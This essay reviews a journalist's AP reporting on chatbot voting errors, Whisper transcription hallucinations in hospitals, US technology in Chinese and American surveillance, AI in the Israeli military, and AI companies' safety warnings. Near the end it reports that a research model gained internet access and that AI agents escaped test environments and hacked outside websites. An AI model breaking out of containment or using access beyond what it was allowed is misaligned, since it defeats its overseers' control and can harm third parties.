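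The companies have since replaced all five models, so the error rates from January 2024 are out of date. But on November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were also recommending candidates. Many more people are now exposed to such answers. In a Pew Research Center survey from earlier in 2026, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. That figure covers all kinds of information, not only information about voting.

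### Whisper

The third story was about software that hospitals had begun using to transcribe patients' visits. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported on October 26 that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken. They interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers.

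This can happen because Whisper generates text rather than simply matching each sound to a word. One part turns the audio into numbers, and another produces the transcript piece by piece, choosing text that is likely given both the audio and the words already written. When a speaker pauses, the audio offers little guidance, and the model may continue with words that often follow such text. Those words then influence the next ones, so a small error can grow into a fluent sentence. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), a paper on reducing these errors, also attributes them to the model's generative design and says that its word-by-word method amplifies them.

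The best-known measurements come from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which used recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One person retelling "Cinderella" broke off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers suspected that Whisper relied too heavily on language modelling and that long pauses triggered the errors. Burke and Schellmann said that nobody was certain of the cause.

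Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long and lasting ten seconds on average. They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and used software to pick out those where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would have missed a hallucination that came out the same both times. The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, for instance because they added violence or a made-up illness.

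The individual accounts in the AP story sound far worse. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected before he tried to improve the model. An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

Much of the gap comes from what people counted. The Michigan researcher and the developer counted whole transcripts, while Koenecke and colleagues counted segments of about ten seconds, and a long transcript gives the model many more chances to make an error. Across the two runs, 312 of 26,280 segment transcripts, or about 1.2%, contained a hallucination. If every ten seconds of a meeting carried that risk independently, a recording would have a 50% chance of containing at least one after about ten minutes, and an 80% chance after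 about 22. A rate of eight in ten for public meetings is therefore compatible with the study.

The calculation is only a rough guide, since errors may cluster and a noisy meeting differs from an interview. The other two accounts lack the details needed to compare them with the study. The AP story does not give the length of the developer's 26,000 transcripts, and if they were short, his experience was much worse than expected from the study. "About half" of 100 hours could mean half the hours or half the files. Only the people who gave these accounts are known to have checked them, and people who have struggled with a fault are more likely than satisfied users to appear in a story about it.

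Hallucination rates are much higher for recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of almost 87% for the same version on a different set. These results vary too widely to give a single hallucination rate for Whisper.

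The AP's October 2024 story left out facts about the study that readers needed. It described the recordings as clear but did not mention that about 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia, who paused far more. This makes little difference to the overall hallucination rate, because Whisper hallucinated in 1.2% of segments from the other speakers, compared with 1.7% for those with aphasia. More importantly, the story reported that Whisper had hallucinated in 187 segments, but not that only 12 of them still produced hallucinations when Koenecke and colleagues ran them again in December 2023. They credited an update to Whisper the month before.

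The story also did not mention that Hilke Schellmann, one of its two reporters, was one of the study's five authors. It did disclose that the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network had supported both the story and the study, and that the AP had a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. Because of Schellmann's double role, the story's main statistical evidence came partly from one of its own reporters, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

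### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a tool that the company Nabla had built on it. Nabla estimated the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. The study's rate can't be applied to those visits, because Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and clinicians had to edit and approve the notes. Burke and Schellmann reported no case of a patient harmed by a false transcript, and said confidentiality made the effects hard to know. The made-up drug in their story, "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from the researchers' interviews, not a hospital.

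An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers and said the company was always studying how to reduce hallucinations and used such feedback in its updates. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. Its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, confirmed that the tool erased the original audio, for "data safety reasons". The erasure was perhaps the story's most important finding, because it holds regardless of the error rate. A doctor who approves a note from memory may miss a plausible false sentence, and afterwards no one can check the note against the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, made the same objection.

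Saunders also thought that OpenAI could solve the problem if it prioritized it, and later research partly supports him. *Calm-Whisper* reports a method that removed over 80% of hallucinations on audio without speech and didn't reduce the accuracy of ordinary transcription. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals, which cut the hallucination rate they had measured from almost 87% to about 27% but slightly reduced accuracy. Neither result shows what OpenAI or Nabla has put into its own products. In September 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* found that Whisper was still widely used and still produced sentences from recordings without speech. Developers have also trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass the fault on to those models.

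Schellmann and her *Careless Whisper* colleagues published a second study in June 2026. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper with five rival services and found hallucinations only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of segments. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia, a much wider gap between speakers with and without aphasia than in the first study. But the researchers had collected the transcripts in October 2023, before the update that cleared up most of the earlier examples.

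Rival products are no longer clearly free of the fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer speech models from other developers on files containing only noise, and several produced text for a quarter or more of them. Such files are a harsher test than an interview, and the paper was written to present a competing system, which scored 4.5%.

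## Surveillance, war and the AI companies' warnings, 2025 and 2026

When the Whisper story appeared, AP reporters were about two years into an investigation of the surveillance technology that American companies had sold to China. The investigation became "Made in America, Watched Worldwide", which won the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting on May 4, 2026. The prize went to Dake Kang, Burke, Byron Tau, Aniruddha Ghosal and Yael Grauer, an independent journalist who contributed (Pulitzer Prizes, 2026). In 2019 Burke had been a finalist only as part of the AP's staff.

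Burke has a byline on only some of the stories. Fortune's copy of the main investigation of China credits Kang, the AP's correspondent in Beijing. Fortune's list of Burke's stories includes one from October 2025 on Washington's role in the sales and two from earlier that year on the Israeli military. She and Tau shared the byline on the Border Patrol story.

### American technology and the Chinese police

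The investigation began when Grauer obtained more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. Landasoft's software flagged people for detention in Xinjiang, the western region where the government put around a million people in camps and prisons. In *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police state*, Kang (2025) described how reporters checked the leak by looking up its phone numbers and comparing its contents with public records. Corporate records showed that Landasoft had resold i2, IBM's software for police analysts. In the emails, Landasoft's staff said they had copied i2 and adapted it for China.

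A whistleblower supplied the other main leak through an intermediary: thousands of pages of classified blueprints and ledgers from Huadi, a Chinese military contractor. Three outside experts judged them authentic. The AP also had more than 4,000 procurement bids and spoke to over 100 sources, many anonymous. Chinese authorities tracked down some of the reporters and took them in for questioning.

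According to the blueprints, IBM worked with Huadi in 2009 on the second phase of the "Golden Shield", China's programme to digitise its police. The aim was predictive policing, which means searching calls, payments, travel and other records for people who might cause trouble, so that officers can act first. Officials in Xinjiang often gave residents a score out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. Allegheny County's child welfare tool, by contrast, did not use race as a factor.

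Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025) follows the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province protesting against the seizure of their land. The government receives their train bookings, purchases and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried about 20 times to take their complaint to Beijing, and masked men have stopped them, often before they could leave.

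IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it did not know of anyone abusing its older systems. It said it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and suspended business with Huadi in 2019. Dell, Cisco, Intel and Amazon's cloud division said they followed export rules. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it knowingly supplied Chinese police or soldiers with technology for upgrading the Golden Shield. The Xinjiang government denied targeting any ethnic group and called the United States "a true surveillance state". Thermo Fisher's website advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as designed for groups including Uyghurs and Tibetans until the AP contacted the company that August.

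The AP concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The evidence for "designed" is strongest for IBM, because the blueprints describe joint work. Much of the other evidence concerns general-purpose products that any large police force buys, such as chips, hard drives and databases. But some sellers plainly knew what the police wanted them for. In 2022 Seagate promoted hard drives that would help police "control key persons", where "key persons" means people on a blacklist. It is much less clear whether any of the sales broke American law. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, said the issues fall in a "gray area".

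### How Washington let the sales continue

Burke, Kang and Tau published a story about that legal uncertainty in October 2025. They reported that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, had repeatedly allowed American companies to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance firms, and that the government had sometimes helped. The University of Chicago's *UChicago alumni earn Pulitzer Prizes for international, local and national reporting* (2026) also highlights the government's help.

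Some gaps in the rules were old. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, Congress banned exports of policing equipment to China, but it did not anticipate newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use. A more recent gap lets a Chinese company that may not buy an advanced chip rent time on one through a cloud service. Burke and her colleagues reported that four attempts in Congress to close this loophole had failed since September 2024, amid heavy lobbying.

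The U.S. government had also acquired a financial interest in the trade. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from selling the H20, an AI chip, in China. Twenty former officials and security experts had already objected that the chips would reach China's military and intelligence services no matter who bought them. Nvidia replied that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance and did not work with the police in China. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to the AP's questions about the deal. In December, after the AP's October story, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

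### The Border Patrol and American drivers

On November 20, 2025, Tau and Burke reported that the Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the United States, most of whom had no reason to suspect it. The reporters relied on eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme who spoke anonymously, dozens of other interviews, and thousands of pages of court and government documents.

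The programme starts with licence plate readers, cameras that record each passing plate with the time and place. Some of the Border Patrol's own cameras sit inside ordinary-looking traffic equipment, and it has also had access to readers run by other agencies and private companies. The records show where a car came from, where it went and which roads it took. An algorithm flags trips that look suspicious, and federal agents may then pass the car's description to local police. An officer finds a reason to stop the driver, such as speeding, a missed turn signal or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The officer then questions the driver, who sees only a traffic stop, and may search the car.

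One such driver was Alek Schott, a Houston man whom a Texas sheriff's deputy pulled over after the Border Patrol took an interest in his overnight trip. The search took more than an hour and turned up nothing, and Schott sued. His case shows that the system can lead police to stop an innocent person, but not how often this happens. Former officials said the Border Patrol had tried to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports, which would make that hard for outsiders to find out.

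Customs and Border Protection, its parent agency, replied that it used plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict internal policies, federal law and constitutional protections governed their use. It would not describe particular uses, citing national security.

Burke had covered a related kind of tracking in 2022, when police were buying phone location data from Fog Data Science. Officers generally used Fog to investigate a known crime or suspect, whereas the Border Patrol's algorithm identifies suspects from their travel patterns. Predictive policing in China works the same way, and the Pulitzer board drew the connection in its citation, which describes surveillance tools spreading worldwide and then returning to America for "secret new uses". The consequences differ greatly, however, because American drivers can sue the police, unlike Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

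### Microsoft, OpenAI and the Israeli military

The AP also counts its reporting on Israel as part of the project, although the Pulitzer citation does not mention it. Michael Biesecker and Sam Mednick, who shared the bylines with Burke, are not among the five named winners.

Their February 2025 story drew on internal company information about how much the Israeli military used Microsoft's services, including OpenAI models that Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud platform. In March 2024 the military's use of these AI services was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, about twice as much as before. It used Azure to process intelligence from mass surveillance, such as transcribed and translated phone calls, and could check the results against its own targeting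 systems.

These numbers measure computing, and a 200-fold rise from a low starting point may include a lot of translation, logistics and office work. They don't show how many targets the military chose with the help of either company's models, or whether a model's error ever killed someone. The Associated Press later summarised the story as showing that American companies had "quietly empowered Israel" to track and kill many more alleged militants, more quickly. That goes further than the usage figures alone support, because the link to targeting depends on what people who knew the military's systems told the reporters.

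The Israeli military said AI helped its analysts identify targets, but that the analysts and senior officers examined the targets together, independently of the AI. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military and pointed to its policies against using its products to harm people. Microsoft declined to comment for the story.

Microsoft gave a fuller answer in an unsigned blog post in May. It confirmed that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military, and said it had also given emergency help with the search for hostages. After concerns from employees and the media, it had carried out a review with an outside firm, which it said had found no evidence "to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But the company conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. This considerably weakens the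 denial, because the review could not check for misuse there.

Microsoft went further that September, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The immediate cause was an investigation by The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, into the military's storage of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said a new review had found evidence supporting parts of that report. The AP had made the relationship public months earlier, but Smith said The Guardian's reporting prompted the decision.

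### Why would AI companies call their own products dangerous?

By September 2026, the heads of the two leading American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were warning that their most advanced models were dangerous. They asked for regulation and for independent tests before release. Some of their warnings were about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a September 27 story that ABC News carried under her sole byline, Burke asked what the companies had to gain.

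Burke's own answer was that the companies may have wanted political successes before the midterm elections in November and money from expected stock market listings. Unnamed experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules in an unregulated market. The danger they describe is usually called regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

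The story also discusses Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had resigned that month and called in a post for a pause in development. Burke wrote, without attribution, that the companies saw the post as a chance to advertise their own caution just when they needed new capital.

Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team who is now a fellow at a Berkeley security lab, argued that talk of unproven threats is a distraction that suits the companies better than talk of data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. Of military AI, she said "these systems are already used to kill people". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were courting investors, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) also reports. He said they could present themselves as the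 safest bet and so attract capital and computing power that smaller rivals then would not get. He called this a "moat" and expected the top companies to build it by "using the safety as the reason".

Rolfes's moat would work through investors' preferences and deals with suppliers even if Congress never passed a law. It is therefore a different advantage from regulatory capture, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. To show capture, one would need to identify a particular rule the companies want and explain how it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. A requirement for expensive tests might do that, unless it applied only to the most powerful models, which small companies don't build.

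Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company had just paused training of its most advanced models, and that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

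The argument from timing is the weakest part of the story. An imminent listing could explain Anthropic's warnings better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, while OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026. The warnings began before September. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Altman was already talking about a "need" to slow development and had discussed it with White House officials. He also said OpenAI had helped word a petition whose signatories, from several leading companies, argued that none of them could risk slowing down alone. July was before an election too, but the United States holds national elections every two years, so a warning in almost any month would come before one.

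Shoker's point about attention is harder to dismiss, although some of the present harms she listed are also evidence for the warnings. Burke reported that AI agents had escaped the closed environments where companies were testing them and had hacked outside websites. These incidents were corporate safety failures in 2026 and also small examples of the loss of control that the companies say they fear. Present harms are easier to separate from the ones the companies warn about in surveillance and war, where people are using the systems more or less as they intend to.

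### Scott Alexander's answer

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responded to arguments of this kind on October 15 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He attributes them to "cynical commentators" without naming Burke or the AP. He distinguishes several versions: that the warnings are advertising, that they distract from harms happening now, and that they are an attempt at regulatory capture. He calls them all "clearly false". He is not neutral, having written the forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom he cites as a witness.

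He first argues that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, have spent much of their time since 2023 warning the public. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked losing large sums in shares by leaving their companies, the opposite of what one would expect if money explained the warnings.

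The people Alexander cites are not all equally independent. He says Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, but Christiano had since announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. Neither fact matters much to the argument, because the survey alone shows that the concern reaches far beyond the companies. However, the survey records opinions, and nobody can yet check those probabilities against results.

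Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He can't have invented the fear in 2013 to help a stock listing in 2026, and Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

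This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies made up the danger, but a weaker one to Burke, whose story is about what they gain from talking about it now. Amodei could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still favour rules that happen to suit Anthropic, perhaps without noticing that they do. His sincerity does not make his proposals good, and "clearly false" is too strong for the version of the claim about regulatory capture, because its truth depends on what the rules would say.

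The warnings could be true even if the companies were proven to have a motive for making them. If a company profits from saying that its models are dangerous, readers should give its word alone less weight and look for evidence from people who don't profit. The survey, the resignations and the incidents that Burke described provide such evidence. Reassurances call for the same caution. Yann LeCun, the third godfather of AI, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Trump, who called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", leads a government that has tied part of the economy to the industry's success.

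### The federal testing centre and Burke's current post

Burke also examined whether anyone independent is testing AI models, in a November 8 story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told her anonymously that the administration had asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from The Information about a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House.

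The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics told Burke they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to her specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

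OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would have little reason to do so, unless it expected the tests to be easy.

Burke remains at the AP in San Francisco, where she leads investigations of technology and its effects on society. She still reports on immigration, and in April 2026 she shared a byline on a story about asylum seekers whom the United States had sent to countries they had never been to. She is also a practitioner fellow at Stanford's CASBS, where she is working on investigations tied to AI, accountability and civil rights.
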